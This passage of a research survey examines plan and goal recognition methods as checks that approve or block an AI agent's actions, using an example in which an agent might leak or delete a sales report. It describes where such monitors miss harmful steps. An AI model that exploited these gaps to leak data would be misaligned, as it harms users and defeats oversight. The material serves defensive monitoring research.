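A simple remedy is to add a catch-all rival, "something else", under which every action that can run is equally likely. Five actions can run at this point, so the catch-all gives the step a probability of 0.2. Moving 0.05 of prior probability from the declared goal to the catch-all leaves the catch-all with 92 percent after the step and the declared goal with 8 percent. This causes more false alarms, because a harmless step that the planner did not expect, such as opening the report to check the month, would also shift probability to the catch-all. *GRAIL* (2026) names novelty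 detection and goal discovery as the tools that recognisers would need for goals outside the list.

A builder can find many of the named rivals by asking what harm the available actions could do. *SkillScope* (2026), a paper on add-ons for agents, lists kinds of action that need special permission: reading sensitive data, sending data out, running commands and making lasting changes. For the sales report, sending data out suggests the rival "an outsider has the report", and making lasting changes suggests "the report is gone". A rival should differ from the declared goal in a way the user would object to. If "Dana has the report as pasted text" were listed as a rival, an agent that pasted the report would look as if it had abandoned its task.

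Software can also propose rival goals as the agent works. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Tan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) studies a game in which observers guess the word a player is spelling with lettered blocks. A program suggests words that could complete the letters stacked so far, then discards those that would make the player's moves irrational. For example, "ink" suggests "pink", but if the player then puts a "t" on top of the "p", "pink" becomes unlikely, because the player would have to move the "t" again. Each round had between 145 and 807 possible words, and the program was about as accurate as one that considered them all, while using a fraction of the computation.

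The same approach could work for an agent. Once the report is in a message, the program could suggest possible recipients. But the program suggests goals that commonly follow from what the agent has done, and an attacker's goal may be rare. A language model can draw on wider knowledge. *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2024) uses one to add and remove candidate goals during a conversation, and it removes goals that seem undesirable or unsafe. That makes sense for an assistant trying to learn what a person wants, but a check has to keep the unsafe goals because its purpose is to detect them.

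### Goals that cover the whole run

So far, a goal has been treated as a condition on the final state. Such a goal cannot rule out publishing the report and then withdrawing it, because the final state is the same as if the report had stayed private. Several of the inexpressible requests in Balyo and colleagues' collection were also about the course of events, such as destroying a base within 30 minutes or checking that a player cannot reach research level 8 before level 6.

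Temporally extended goals put conditions on the whole sequence of states. Researchers usually write them in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "eventually" (◇), "always" (□) and "until" (U) to ordinary logic. The sales report goal could become

◇ has(Dana, report) ∧ □ ¬public(report),

meaning that Dana gets the report at some point and that the report is never public. "Don't send it until I approve" becomes ¬sent U approved. This holds if the user approves at some point and the agent has sent nothing in any earlier state.

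*Temporally Extended Goal Recognition in Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Domain Models* (Pereira, Fuggitti and colleagues, 2023) shows how to use such goals with an existing planner. The method first turns the formula into a finite automaton, a small machine that changes state as events occur. The automaton for the sales report needs three states: not yet delivered, delivered, and "has been public", which it can never leave. The method then adds the automaton's states to the planning problem as extra facts and inserts a step after each action to update them. The result is an ordinary planning problem whose goal is for the automaton to end in an accepting state, here "delivered". In tests on six planning domains, the method recognised temporally extended goals accurately.

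Using an automaton partly fixes the reachability test, which allowed any harm that the agent could undo. The automaton records that the report was public, so withdrawing the report no longer restores the earlier state. Publishing the report therefore makes the goal unreachable, and the test blocks it.

Temporal formulas are harder to translate. The system in *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) produced well-formed formulas 93.7 percent of the time, but only 27.8 percent had the right meaning. The best of the general-purpose models in the comparison, all from 2024, reached 15.4 percent. Letting users resolve ambiguities makes a large difference. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) cites another system whose accuracy was 86 percent with this help and 44 percent without it. A builder can avoid much of the problem by writing common limits, such as "never public", by hand once and leaving only the object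 to fill in.

### When the action model is wrong

A correct goal is of little use if the table of actions is wrong. If paste_report lacked the effect "report in message", pasting would look pointless and the check would raise a false alarm. If attach_report and paste_report both lacked the precondition "message open", no plan would need open_mail, and the redundancy test would wrongly flag it. Leaving out a harmful effect leads to misses. If the table doesn't record that a share link makes the report public, the check won't detect that creating one violates the limit □ ¬public(report).

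Language models can draft these tables but have had trouble finding the mistakes in them. In a preliminary experiment in *Text2World* (2025), a language model checked generated action models for errors such as missing preconditions and contradictory effects. It was right 55 percent of the time, close to chance.

Pereira developed a way to recognise goals when parts of the model are uncertain. The modeller marks some preconditions and effects as possible instead of certain. With *K* such marks, any of 2^*K* models could be the true one. In one kitchen domain, the average was about 10^25 models, far too many to try one by one.

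Pereira's recogniser instead collects landmarks that follow from the certain effects and landmarks that follow from the possible ones. As it observes the agent, it adds landmarks the first pass missed. It then scores each candidate goal by the landmarks the agent has achieved. To find landmarks, it optimistically ignores possible preconditions and possible removals, and treats possible additions as certain.

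Pereira tested this in 15 domains, marking 20 to 80 percent of each model as doubtful, and compared it with an earlier landmark method that ignored the doubtful entries. The F1 score in the table combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1. Spread is the average number of goals the recogniser returned.

| Share of the model in doubt | F1, using doubtful entries | F1, ignoring them | Spread, using them | Spread, ignoring them |
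|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.75 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 1.53 |
| 40% | 0.74 | 0.36 | 1.46 | 2.27 |
| 60% | 0.68 | 0.31 | 1.75 | 3.32 |
| 80% | 0.65 | 0.34 | 1.98 | 4.85 |

The recogniser's F1 score fell by only 0.10 as the doubtful share rose from 20 to 80 percent. Most of the landmarks it missed at first mattered, since it still scored between 0.63 and 0.71 using only the kind it adds during observation. It took at most 2.7 seconds per problem in 13 of the domains, but most problems in the other two, including Sokoban, exceeded the two-minute limit.

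These results depend on the modeller knowing which effects are in doubt, because the method has no protection against a missing effect that nobody marked as possible. The optimistic reading is also risky in a check that has to block harmful actions. If the table listed "report gone from the drive" as a possible effect, the method would assume that the report survives. A cautious check would assume that possible effects happen if they are harmful and don't happen if they are helpful, but it would raise more false alarms.

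## Testing an action with a planner

A check can use a planner to compare the lowest cost of reaching a goal with a plan that includes the proposed action and with one that avoids it. The action is a detour if including it raises the cost, and it helps if avoiding it raises the cost. Researchers developed this comparison to recognise hidden goals, so it needs some changes before it can verify that an action serves a stated goal.

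### Requiring a cheapest plan

The 2009 method of Ramírez and Geffner keeps a goal if some optimal plan for it contains the observed actions in order. An ordinary planner has no input for observations, so the method rewrites them as extra goals:

1. For each observed action, add a copy of the action to the model. The copy also adds a new fact, which records that the agent has taken this step.
2. Make each copy after the first require the record of the step before it, so that the records can only build up in the observed order.
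3. Find the lowest cost of reaching the goal.
4. Find the lowest cost of reaching the goal together with all the records. If the two costs are equal, the goal explains the observations.

Suppose an observer has seen find_report and then attach_report. Getting the report to Dana has a plan cost of 5 whether or not the plan must include these two actions, so the method keeps this goal. It keeps the goal of getting the report to an outsider for the same reason. Deleting the report has a plan cost of 3, which rises to 5 if the agent must also attach the report, so the method drops this goal.

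Ramírez and Geffner give an example with six lettered blocks in a tower. The agent may want to spell "year", "yeast" or "tray". The observer sees it lift T off A, lift R off E and later pick T up from the table. A plan that includes these moves takes more steps than necessary to spell "year" or "yeast", but not to spell "tray", so only "tray" remains as a possible goal.

The method needs two planner runs per goal. The second is quicker because the planner can abandon any partial plan whose cost exceeds the one found in the first run.

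The method tests each goal separately, so a verifier can run it on the declared goal alone. It then amounts to the cheapest-plan test and raises the same false alarms over steps such as paste_report, because it assumes the agent never wastes a step. A builder could allow some extra cost, which Ramírez and Geffner suggest as a measure of how far an agent has strayed from its best plans. In the sales report example, though, any allowance large enough to admit pasting, which adds 2, would also admit send_to_outsider and delete_report, which are harmful but add only 1 each.

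The method also lets plans include actions that the observer missed. If every action needs the check's approval, none are hidden, so the check should not assume hidden steps. To rule them out, Ramírez and Geffner delete from the model any action that the observer would have seen but didn't. This works for a finished run. During a run, it would delete send_to_Dana just because the agent has not sent anything yet. A check made during a run can instead plan from the current state, which fixes the past and leaves every future action available.

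### Turning extra cost into a probability

A year later, *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2010) introduced a method that allows for wasted steps. In its main example, an agent crosses an 11-by-11 grid towards one of six destinations by an indirect route. The path fits no optimal plan for any destination, so the 2009 method would reject all six, including the one the agent eventually reaches. The 2010 method ranks them instead. After six steps, the observed path adds about 3.2 to the cost of reaching destination A and only about 0.8 to the cost of reaching C, so the method ranks C as more likely than A.

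For each goal *G*, the planner finds two costs: c(*G*, *O*), the lowest cost of a plan for *G* that contains the observations *O* in order, and c(*G*, ¬*O*), the lowest cost of a plan for *G* that does not. The second plan may still include most of the observed actions, as long as it omits one or changes their order. Ramírez and Geffner give each observed action an extra effect that records it if the previous observed action has already been recorded. This replaces the copies of actions they needed before. Any standard planner can then plan for *G* with the last record present, for the first cost, or absent, for the second.

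The method assumes that the probability of a course of action falls exponentially with its cost. The probabilities of seeing *O* and of not seeing it are then proportional to exp(−*b* c(*G*, *O*)) and exp(−*b* c(*G*, ¬*O*)). They must add up to 1, which gives

P(*O* | *G*) = 1 / (1 + exp(*b* (c(*G*, *O*) − c(*G*, ¬*O*)))).

The number *b* sets how strongly the agent prefers low costs. Bayes' rule then combines these likelihoods with the prior probabilities of the goals.

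Suppose attach_report is the only observation, *b* = 1 and the priors are equal. Getting the report to Dana costs 5 with this action and 7 without it, because the agent would have to paste the report instead. The costs are the same for getting it to the outsider. Deleting the report costs 5 with attach_report, because the agent must first open a message, and 3 without it. The differences are −2, −2 and 2, and the likelihoods are about 0.88, 0.88 and 0.12. Dividing each likelihood by their sum gives posterior probabilities of about 0.47 for Dana, 0.47 for the outsider and 0.06 for deletion.

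Attaching the report therefore supports the declared goal but is also consistent with other goals. A check that required a probability above one half would block this step, even though every optimal plan includes it.

These numbers hold only if attach_report is the sole observation. If the check enters the whole run so far (open_drive, find_report, open_mail, attach_report), the cost without the observations drops from 7 to 5, because the agent could have opened the mail program first. The likelihood for Dana then falls from 0.88 to 0.5, although the agent has done nothing wrong. *A Fast Goal Recognition Technique based on Interaction Estimates* (E-Martín, R-Moreno and Smith, 2015) describes a similar jump in a small grid. A goal at the end of the only shortest path scores 0.88, but if the goal moves so that a second path is equally short, it scores no better than its rival. A check can avoid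 this by testing the proposed action by itself, or by requiring only the orderings that matter. The 2009 paper notes that a partial order can replace the strict sequence.

Part of the problem is that the formula compares only the best plan of each kind. Ramírez and Geffner acknowledge that if a goal has four optimal plans and one contains the observations, the formula gives a probability of one half, whereas counting plans would give one quarter. In the sales report example, one of the three optimal plans matches the run above, so counting them would give one third.

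The result also depends on *b*. At *b* = 0.1, the likelihoods of 0.88 and 0.12 become 0.55 and 0.45, so the action provides almost no evidence about the goal. No value of *b* helps if the agent's costs differ from the observer's. The method allows for an agent that is careless about costs, but it assumes that the agent and observer assign the same costs to actions. That assumption is doubtful for a language model that has no reason to assign pasting three times the cost of attaching.

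### What the comparison would block

A verifier could instead use only the likelihood of the declared goal, which, unlike the posterior probability, is not automatically 1 when only one goal is listed. A likelihood above 0.5 means that avoiding the action would cost more than taking it. But this test has the same weakness as a cost allowance, as the following table shows. The table uses *b* = 1 and equal priors, and treats each proposed action as the only observation.

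| Proposed action | Likelihood if the goal is Dana | If the goal is the outsider | If the goal is deletion | Posterior for Dana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| attach_report | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| paste_report | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.46 |
| send_to_Dana | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| send_to_outsider | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| delete_report | 0.27 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.17 |

The test needs to compare Dana's declared goal with rival goals, because likelihood under Dana's goal alone makes pasting (0.12) look worse than emailing the report to the outsider (0.27). Pasting is inefficient for an agent serving Dana, but it is equally inefficient for one serving the outsider, so it doesn't indicate which of them the agent serves. Emailing the report to the outsider fits the outsider's goal far better than Dana's.

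A verifier could therefore block an action if it is more likely under some rival goal than under the declared goal. In the example, this rule blocks send_to_outsider and delete_report and approves the other six actions. It approves attach_report despite the tie between Dana and the outsider, which a recogniser would have to resolve.

The rule should compare likelihoods, not posterior probabilities. Most agents do what they should, so a realistic prior for the declared goal is high. With priors of 0.9 for Dana and 0.05 for each rival, the posterior for Dana after send_to_outsider is still 0.82. A check that approved any action probably meant for Dana would therefore allow the leak.

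The code needs to handle separately the case where no plan can reach the goal without the action. Every plan for Dana includes send_to_Dana, so the cost without it is infinite. The likelihood should then be 1, but a program that subtracts infinity may return an error.

The method also requires a lot of computation. With the declared goal and two rivals, checking each proposed action takes six planner runs. In Ramírez and Geffner's experiments, word-building problems with 20 possible goals needed 40 plans each. An optimal planner took between 20 and 35 minutes per problem. A planner that stopped at the first plan it found took about 53 seconds, but its results were less accurate.

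### Reusing costs between actions

Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains*, study agents whose goal is to reach a destination on a map. They replace the cost without the observations with the lowest cost of reaching the goal by any route. This cost doesn't depend on what the agent does, so the planner can compute it once at the start and reuse it. Each new observation then takes one planner run per goal instead of two.

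They prove that the result is the same except when every optimal plan contains the observations. In *Cost-Based Goal Recognition for the Path-Planning Domain* (2018), an earlier, shorter account, this exception never came up in 990 test problems, and the simpler formula cut computing time by more than half.

However, the exception is common when a check tests one action at a time. Every optimal plan for reaching Dana includes attach_report, so the simpler formula gives a difference of 5 − 5 = 0 instead of the original's −2, and a likelihood for Dana of 0.5 instead of 0.88. The verdicts in the example stay the same because the simpler formula still ranks the outsider above Dana after send_to_outsider, and deletion above Dana after delete_report.

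The original formula isn't obviously better where the two disagree. Masters and Sardina imagine a passenger who boards the London Underground's Circle Line at Edgware Road and is next seen at Great Portland Street. King's Cross, Moorgate and Liverpool Street all lie further along the line. The simpler formula ranks them equally, but the original ranks King's Cross first because going the other way round the loop would lengthen the journey to King's Cross the most. Masters and Sardina question whether this is a reason to think the passenger is going there.

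Their second shortcut ignores the route altogether. It ranks goals by

c(current location, *G*) − c(start, *G*),

with the lowest value first. This works because the cost of the journey so far is the same for every goal and cancels out of the comparison.

Masters and Sardina show that the shortcut works only if the observations reveal the full state, or at least every fact that affects the remaining costs. Suppose an observer sees someone load a gun and later arrive at an airport, and the possible goals are shooting an ambassador and going on holiday. The latest observation, "at the airport", is not enough because it does not show whether the person is carrying the gun or a suitcase.

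A check on a software agent may be able to meet this condition, since the check receives every action and can keep the state up to date. After attach_report, Dana and the outsider are each one step away, down from five at the start, so both score −4. Deletion is one step away, down from three, so it scores −2. This ranking matches that of the longer calculation.

To verify the declared goal alone, the check can compute how much an action adds to the total cost, which is the action's own cost plus the remaining cost after it, minus the remaining cost before it. For paste_report, the added cost is 3 + 1 − 2 = 2. For send_to_outsider, once the report is in the message, it is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The check takes one planner run per action, because the remaining cost after one action is also the remaining cost before the next. It assumes as much about the agent's rationality as the cost allowance did,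 and it misjudges the same two actions.

Ignoring the route also means missing a report that was briefly public, unless the state keeps a record of it.

To save effort, Masters and Sardina also suggest that staff at an airport with a sensitive gate could work out in advance where that gate becomes a person's most likely destination, and watch only those places. Similarly, a check could run the tests that need more computation only when the agent is one or two actions away from achieving a harmful rival goal. The agent is one action away from deleting the report as soon as it finds it, and one action away from sending it to an outsider once the report is in the message.

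### Counting landmarks

A check can use landmarks, the facts that every plan for a goal must make true, instead of running a planner. Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi (2019), in *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning*, find them by working backwards from the goal. If the goal is for Dana to have the report, only send_to_Dana achieves it, and that action needs "report in message", so that fact is a candidate landmark. Two actions, attach_report and paste_report, can make it true, and both need "report found" and "message open", so those facts are candidates too.

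To confirm a candidate landmark, the program removes every action that produces it and tests whether the goal can still be reached, assuming for simplicity that actions never remove facts. If the goal cannot be reached, the candidate is a landmark. This test is fast, but the search can miss some landmarks because finding all of them is as hard as planning.

Dana's goal has five landmarks: the drive is open, the report is found, a message is open, the report is in the message, and Dana has the report. The outsider goal shares the first four. The deletion goal has three: the drive is open, the report is found, and the report is gone.

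The plain score for a goal is the fraction of its landmarks seen so far. For goals made up of several facts, Pereira and colleagues average the facts' scores. They also propose a weighted score, in which a landmark that belongs to *n* candidate goals counts 1/*n*. "Report found" belongs to all three goals, so it counts a third, while "Dana has the report" belongs to only one and counts in full.

| Latest action | Plain: Dana | Plain: outsider | Plain: deletion | Weighted: Dana | Weighted: outsider | Weighted: deletion |
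|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| find_report | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| attach_report | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| send_to_outsider | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

The method of Pereira and colleagues returns every goal whose score is within a set threshold of the highest. A verifier could approve an action if the declared goal is still among them. With the plain score, no threshold approves find_report and rejects send_to_outsider. After find_report, the deletion goal leads the Dana goal by 0.27, only because deletion needs fewer steps in total, while after send_to_outsider the outsider goal leads by just 0.20. With the weighted score, the leads are 0.15 and 0.37, so a threshold of 0.25 approves the first action and rejects the second.

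Pereira and colleagues prove that the correct goal always scores highest or ties for highest, provided the observer sees the complete plan and no candidate goal is part of another. The guarantee does not cover unfinished runs, which a check has to judge.

Facts that hold before the agent starts can distort the scores further. In one of Pereira and colleagues' examples, the word "RED" has 6 of its 10 landmarks after two observed moves, but 3 of those 6 come from the initial position of the blocks. In *Planning Landmark Based Goal Recognition Revisited* (2023), Wilken, Cohausz and colleagues point out that counting such facts favours goals with few other landmarks. If the user's drive were already open, the deletion goal would score 0.33 and the Dana goal 0.20 before the agent had done anything. Wilken and colleagues leave these landmarks out and report better recognition.

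The scores also never fall. Once Dana has the report, the declared goal scores 1 and no rival can score higher, so the agent could then email the outsider without being flagged. A verifier can avoid this by checking how each action changes the scores and flagging any action that makes a new landmark true for a rival but none for the declared goal. That rule catches send_to_outsider and delete_report at any point in the run. It also lets the agent open the report to check the month, because that step changes no score.

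Like the necessity test, this test can fail when there is a second route to the goal. If the agent could also use make_link to give Dana the report, attach_report would achieve none of the landmarks for Dana's goal, although it would still help. The outsider goal would still need a message. After attach_report, the outsider goal would score 0.80 and Dana's goal 0.67, and the rule about changes would falsely flag an ordinary attachment.

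Landmarks hold for long plans as well as short ones, so the method does not assume that the agent acts efficiently.

### Estimating costs with a linear program

*An LP-Based Approach for Goal Recognition as Planning* (Meneguzzi, Miotto and colleagues, 2020) again uses plan costs, but estimates them without searching for a plan. It uses a linear program, an optimisation problem in which the constraints and the quantity to minimise are both linear. The unknowns are the number of times a plan uses each action.

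For Dana, landmarks require the plan to use open_drive, find_report, open_mail and send_to_Dana at least once each, and attach_report or paste_report at least once. The lowest total cost that satisfies these constraints is 5. To account for an observed action, the method requires the plan to use it at least as many times as the observer has seen it. Requiring one use of paste_report raises the total to 7, so the estimated extra cost is 2, the same as a planner would find.

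In Meneguzzi and colleagues' example, an agent takes seven steps to a goal that is three steps away. Another goal is also three steps away, but a plan to reach it that includes the observed steps would take nine. That is four extra steps for the first goal and six for the second, so the method correctly picks the first. A recogniser only has to find the goal with fewer extra steps. If the first goal were the declared one, a verifier would still have to decide whether four extra steps are too many, or compare the goal with its rivals as before.

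The estimate can be too low. For the deletion goal, the landmarks require open_drive, find_report and delete_report, and adding attach_report brings the total to 4. The plan actually needs 5 actions, because attaching the report also requires an open message, which the program leaves out. *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming* adds landmarks for the preconditions of the observed actions, which would include open_mail and raise the estimate to 5. The counts still don't record order, so they can't show whether the agent asked for approval before or after it sent the report.

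The same paper proves that this estimate never exceeds the true cost of a plan containing the observations. If a verifier uses an optimal planner once, at the start, to find the exact cost of the declared goal, and then uses linear programs for each action, it never overstates the extra cost, so it may miss detours but won't report false ones.

The linear program also has a setting for unreliable sensors, which should stay at zero in a check. It lets the program ignore a fraction of the observations, choosing those that are hardest to explain. Suppose the agent opens the drive, finds the report, opens a message, attaches the report and emails it to the outsider. At 20 percent, the program can ignore one of these five actions. If it ignores send_to_outsider, the run fits Dana's goal at no extra cost.

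E-Martín and colleagues estimate costs without a planner, by tracking how much more or less it costs to achieve two facts together than separately. In the sales report example, getting the report to Dana costs 5 and getting it to the outsider costs 5, but doing both costs 6 rather than 10, because most of the steps are the same. They then put the estimated costs into Ramírez and Geffner's formula. They avoided the planner because, by their account, finding all the plans for even fairly simple logistics and block-stacking problems could take 15 to 30 minutes.

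The table gives the number of runs for a check with one declared goal and two rivals, except in the first row, where the check tests the declared goal alone.

| Method | Before the first action | For each proposed action |
|---|---|---|
| Ramírez and Geffner, 2009 | 1 planner run | 1 planner run with a cost limit |
| Ramírez and Geffner, 2010 | None | 6 planner runs |
| Masters and Sardina, simpler formula | 3 planner runs | 3 planner runs |
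| Masters and Sardina, current state only | 3 planner runs | 3 planner runs from the current state |
| Pereira and colleagues, landmarks | Landmark search for 3 goals | No planner runs, only a count |
| Meneguzzi and colleagues, linear programs | 3 linear programs | 3 linear programs |

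## Testing an action against a library of accepted plans

A plan library gives a more direct test than a planner does, because an action passes only if it fits one of the accepted ways to do the task. A planner accepts any sequence of actions that reaches the goal, so the tests in the previous section had to use costs or landmarks to separate useful steps from harmful ones.

### Writing the library

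Geib, Maraist and Goldman (2008), in *A New Probabilistic Plan Recognition Algorithm Based on String Rewriting*, define a plan library as a kind of grammar. Each rule has the form

*A* → *α* : *φ*

where *A* is a task, *α* lists its steps and *φ* lists the ordering constraints between them. A step is either a basic action or a smaller task with rules of its own. If a task has several rules, they are alternative methods, and the agent may use any of them. Steps can come in any order unless *φ* restricts it. An ordinary grammar fixes the order of the symbols in a rule, so its author would have to write a separate rule for every permitted order.

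A library for the sales report needs four rules:

| Task | Steps | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Send to Dana | Fetch, open_mail, Insert, send_to_Dana | Fetch and open_mail before Insert, Insert before send_to_Dana |
| Fetch | open_drive, find_report | open_drive before find_report |
| Insert | attach_report | |
| Insert | paste_report | |

These rules allow six plans, because the agent can open the mail program at any of three points and can either attach the report or paste it.

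Rules with parameters avoid the need to write a new library for every colleague and every file. *Comparing Plan Recognition Algorithms Through Standard Plan Libraries* (Mirsky, Galun and colleagues, 2022) mentions a recogniser called CRADLE that accepts such rules. The first rule could become "Send(file, person)", and the user's request would supply the March report and Dana. The last step would then have to use the same person as the task, so an email to anyone else would not match.

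### Parsing the agent's actions

Recognising a plan from a library resembles parsing a sentence. The observed actions are the words, and the recogniser looks for tasks that could have produced them. But ordinary parsers assume one complete sentence at a time, whereas people mix their plans. Geib and colleagues give the example of someone looking after a small child, doing the laundry and cleaning the kitchen at once.

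The recogniser therefore builds explanations. An explanation is a set of partly built plans that together account for every observed action, with each action belonging to exactly one plan. The same actions may have many explanations.

Geib and Goldman's recogniser PHATT (Probabilistic Hostile Agent Task Tracker) builds them one action at a time. For each new action, it looks for every place where the action could go:

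1. The action may be the next step of a plan that has already begun.
2. It may be the first step of a subtask that such a plan still needs. PHATT then attaches a small tree that runs from the subtask down to the action.
3. It may start a new plan.

If an action fits in several places in an explanation, PHATT copies the explanation and puts the action in a different place in each copy. If the action fits nowhere, PHATT discards the explanation.

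Suppose the library also contains two rival tasks. "Send to outsider" differs from "Send to Dana" only in its last step, and "Delete" consists of Fetch followed by delete_report. The agent opens the drive, finds the report, opens a message, pastes the report and then tries to email the outsider.

| Action | Steps left in "Send to Dana" | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| open_drive | find_report, open_mail, Insert, send_to_Dana | 3 |
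| find_report | open_mail, Insert, send_to_Dana | 3 |
| open_mail | Insert, send_to_Dana | 8 |
| paste_report | send_to_Dana | 2 |
| send_to_outsider | no place for this action | 1 |

The number rises to eight because open_mail can either continue an existing plan or start a new one. For instance, the agent might have fetched the report to delete it and opened a message for some other reason. Pasting rules out all of these mixed explanations, because Insert requires both earlier actions to belong to the same plan.

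The verifier accepts an action if at least one explanation places it under the declared task. It accepts paste_report because Insert is the next step of "Send to Dana" and pasting is one of the two methods for Insert. It rejects send_to_outsider because the only step left in the declared task is send_to_Dana, and the one remaining explanation places the action under the rival task. After blocking the email, the verifier should restore the two explanations it had before, so that the agent can still send the report to Dana.

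The verifier also rejects a plan that the action model allowed, in which the agent emails the outsider first and Dana second, because the rules for "Send to Dana" don't include the first email.

A verifier can simplify the check by using a library that contains only plans for the declared task. Unlike the planner-based probabilities, a parser doesn't need rival goals for comparison. Most wrong actions don't fit any plan in the library, so the parser finds no explanation for them and the verifier can block them.

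The verifier must also allow the task only once. Otherwise, PHATT could treat open_mail as the start of a second "Send to Dana", and the agent could send Dana the report repeatedly. With this limit, the example has one explanation at every step until send_to_outsider, which has none.

### Keeping only the steps still to come

Copying whole trees takes time, and PHATT uses only their unfinished edges to decide where the next action can go. Geib and colleagues built a successor, Yappr (Yet Another Probabilistic Plan Recognizer), that keeps only those edges. The middle column of the table above shows what Yappr would store for "Send to Dana". Before the agent starts, Yappr turns the library into rules for updating the stored edges. One rule replaces "Send to Dana" with "find_report, open_mail, Insert, send_to_Dana" when the observer sees open_drive.

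In tests with 100 possible tasks and plans of nine actions, Yappr took 7 milliseconds on average when the steps had a fixed order, and PHATT took 41. When the steps could come in any order, Yappr took about 16 seconds, and PHATT did not finish within several minutes. Both still have to consider the same number of explanations, which can grow exponentially.

Yappr finds the top-level task quickly, but its main limitation is that it must rebuild the trees to answer questions about how the agent is carrying out that task. This hardly affects a verifier, which mostly needs the top-level task and the list of next steps. A builder can also treat that list as a set of permissions that changes after every action. Once the agent has found the report, for example, the only action it may take is open_mail.

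Both recognisers can also estimate probabilities. Yappr scores each explanation by multiplying the prior probabilities of its tasks, the probability of each choice between methods, and the chance that the agent would pick each observed action from those available then. A task's probability is the total score of the explanations that contain it, divided by the total score of all explanations. With priors of 0.9 for Dana and 0.05 for each rival, Dana's task has a probability of about 0.95 after paste_report and 0 after send_to_outsider. The planner-based formula still gave Dana 0.82 after that email.

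Geib and colleagues also suggest handling actions that belong to no known plan by letting every action count as a task in itself. Yappr can then explain any run, and it gives less weight to explanations with more tasks. A verifier that used this feature could not approve an action just because an explanation exists, since even the email to the outsider would be explained, as a separate task alongside an unfinished "Send to Dana".

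### Marking a single graph

*Fast and Complete Symbolic Plan Recognition* (Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka, 2005) presents a method called SBR (Symbolic Behavior Recognition) that avoids listing explanations after every action. SBR represents the whole library as one graph, with edges from each task to its steps and from each step to the next. When an action occurs, SBR finds every matching place in the graph, marks it with the current time and passes the mark up to the tasks above it.

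A mark at time *t* survives only if one of three conditions holds:

- The same step had a mark at time *t* − 1, so the agent is still doing it.
- The step follows another step that had a mark at time *t* − 1.
- The step is the first in its task, and nothing has to come before it.

*Hybrid Symbolic-Probabilistic Plan Recognizer* (Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka, 2006) illustrates this with a library of what passengers do at an airport. The first observation matches a step called "position", which appears in four places. One is under "board", which has to follow "security". Since nobody has seen the passenger at security, SBR rules out "board" and the "position" step under it. It also rules out a "position" step that has to follow a visit to the coffee stand or a shop. The passenger must therefore be at the entrance or at security.

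These rules are fast to apply, but they check only the previous step, which can cause both false alarms and misses. Suppose a builder draws the sales report library as a fixed sequence: Fetch, open_mail, Insert, send_to_Dana. If the agent opens the drive, then the mail program, and then finds the report, find_report loses its mark because open_drive, the step before it in the plan, was marked two steps ago. The rules therefore raise a false alarm on one of the three optimal plans. A later extension handles this case by recording where the agent interrupted a task.

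The opposite error, accepting an action too early, could be more serious. The three conditions don't require a task to be finished before the next one begins. Suppose the library had a task "Get approval" that had to come before sending and consisted of request_approval and receive_approval. As soon as the agent requested approval, "Get approval" would have a mark, and the agent could send without waiting for approval. A builder who used SBR to check actions would have to add a condition that the last step of the earlier task has a mark.

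Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka, who developed SBR, have also worked on a problem close to verification. *Keyhole Adversarial Plan Recognition for Recognition of Suspicious and Anomalous Behavior* distinguishes two ways to look for dangerous behaviour. One looks for a match in a library of known threats. The other uses a library of normal behaviour and raises an alarm when nothing matches. The second, which they call a set membership query, needs no probabilities because it only checks whether the library can explain the behaviour.

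A check on an agent can run the same test with a much smaller library, since it has to cover only one task. But a failed match doesn't show how serious the problem is. Opening the report to check the month and sending it to an outsider both produce the same result, a failed match. As Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka note, there is no accepted way to measure how far a sequence of actions is from a library that doesn't contain it.

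### Giving the library to a planner

The libraries so far have no preconditions or effects. Hierarchical task networks (HTNs) add them, and Höller, Behnke and colleagues, in *Plan and Goal Recognition as HTN Planning*, show how an ordinary HTN planner can then do the recognition. They rewrite the problem as follows:

1. Add a new top-level task that the planner can break down into any one of the candidate goals.
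2. Add a copy of each observed action. Each copy can run only after the one before it, and all other actions must wait until the last copy has run.
3. Wherever a method uses one of these actions, let the planner use either the original or a copy. Without this step, no method would lead to the copies.
4. Add a final action that can run only if all the copies have run.

Any plan that the planner finds must start with the observed actions. The plan's first breakdown gives the recognised goal, and the actions after the observed ones predict what the agent will do next. One planner run covers all the candidate goals, whereas Ramírez and Geffner's method needed two runs for each.

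To verify an action, a check would make the declared task the only candidate in step 1, add the proposed action after the observed ones, and approve the action if the planner finds a plan. This some-plan test approved all eight actions when the planner could combine them freely, but it works here because an HTN planner cannot insert an action that no method calls for. After paste_report, the planner finds a plan that ends with send_to_Dana, but after send_to_outsider it finds none.

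The preconditions also let the author leave out most of the ordering constraints. Both attach_report and paste_report require a found report and an open message, so the planner would still put the steps in the right order.

Höller and colleagues tested the method on two collections of problems. Monroe covers disaster response and has 10 kinds of goal, such as clearing a road or setting up a shelter. Kitchen covers preparing meals of up to three courses. With a limit of 10 minutes, the planner solved 84 percent of the Monroe problems and 99 percent of the Kitchen problems. The median times were 43 seconds and 3.7 seconds respectively, which would be long delays before every click. A timeout doesn't prove that no plan exists, so the action may still be legitimate and the software should ask the user.

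One weakness in the Monroe results would not matter to a verifier. The recogniser did badly on the goal of providing heat to a particular person, because the actions only involve supplying power and heat to the place where that person is. If several people are there, the actions don't show which one the agent means to help. The user's goal already names the person, so a verifier only has to check that the heat goes to the right place.

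Parsers can also work with HTNs. In *Using Earley Parser for Recognizing Totally Ordered Hierarchical Plans*, Pantůčková and Barták treat each method as a grammar rule. They use a standard parsing algorithm to find possible trees, then check the preconditions and other constraints. In one example, a truck drives to a package, picks it up and drives to another location. The parser identifies the task as delivering the package there, with unloading still to come.

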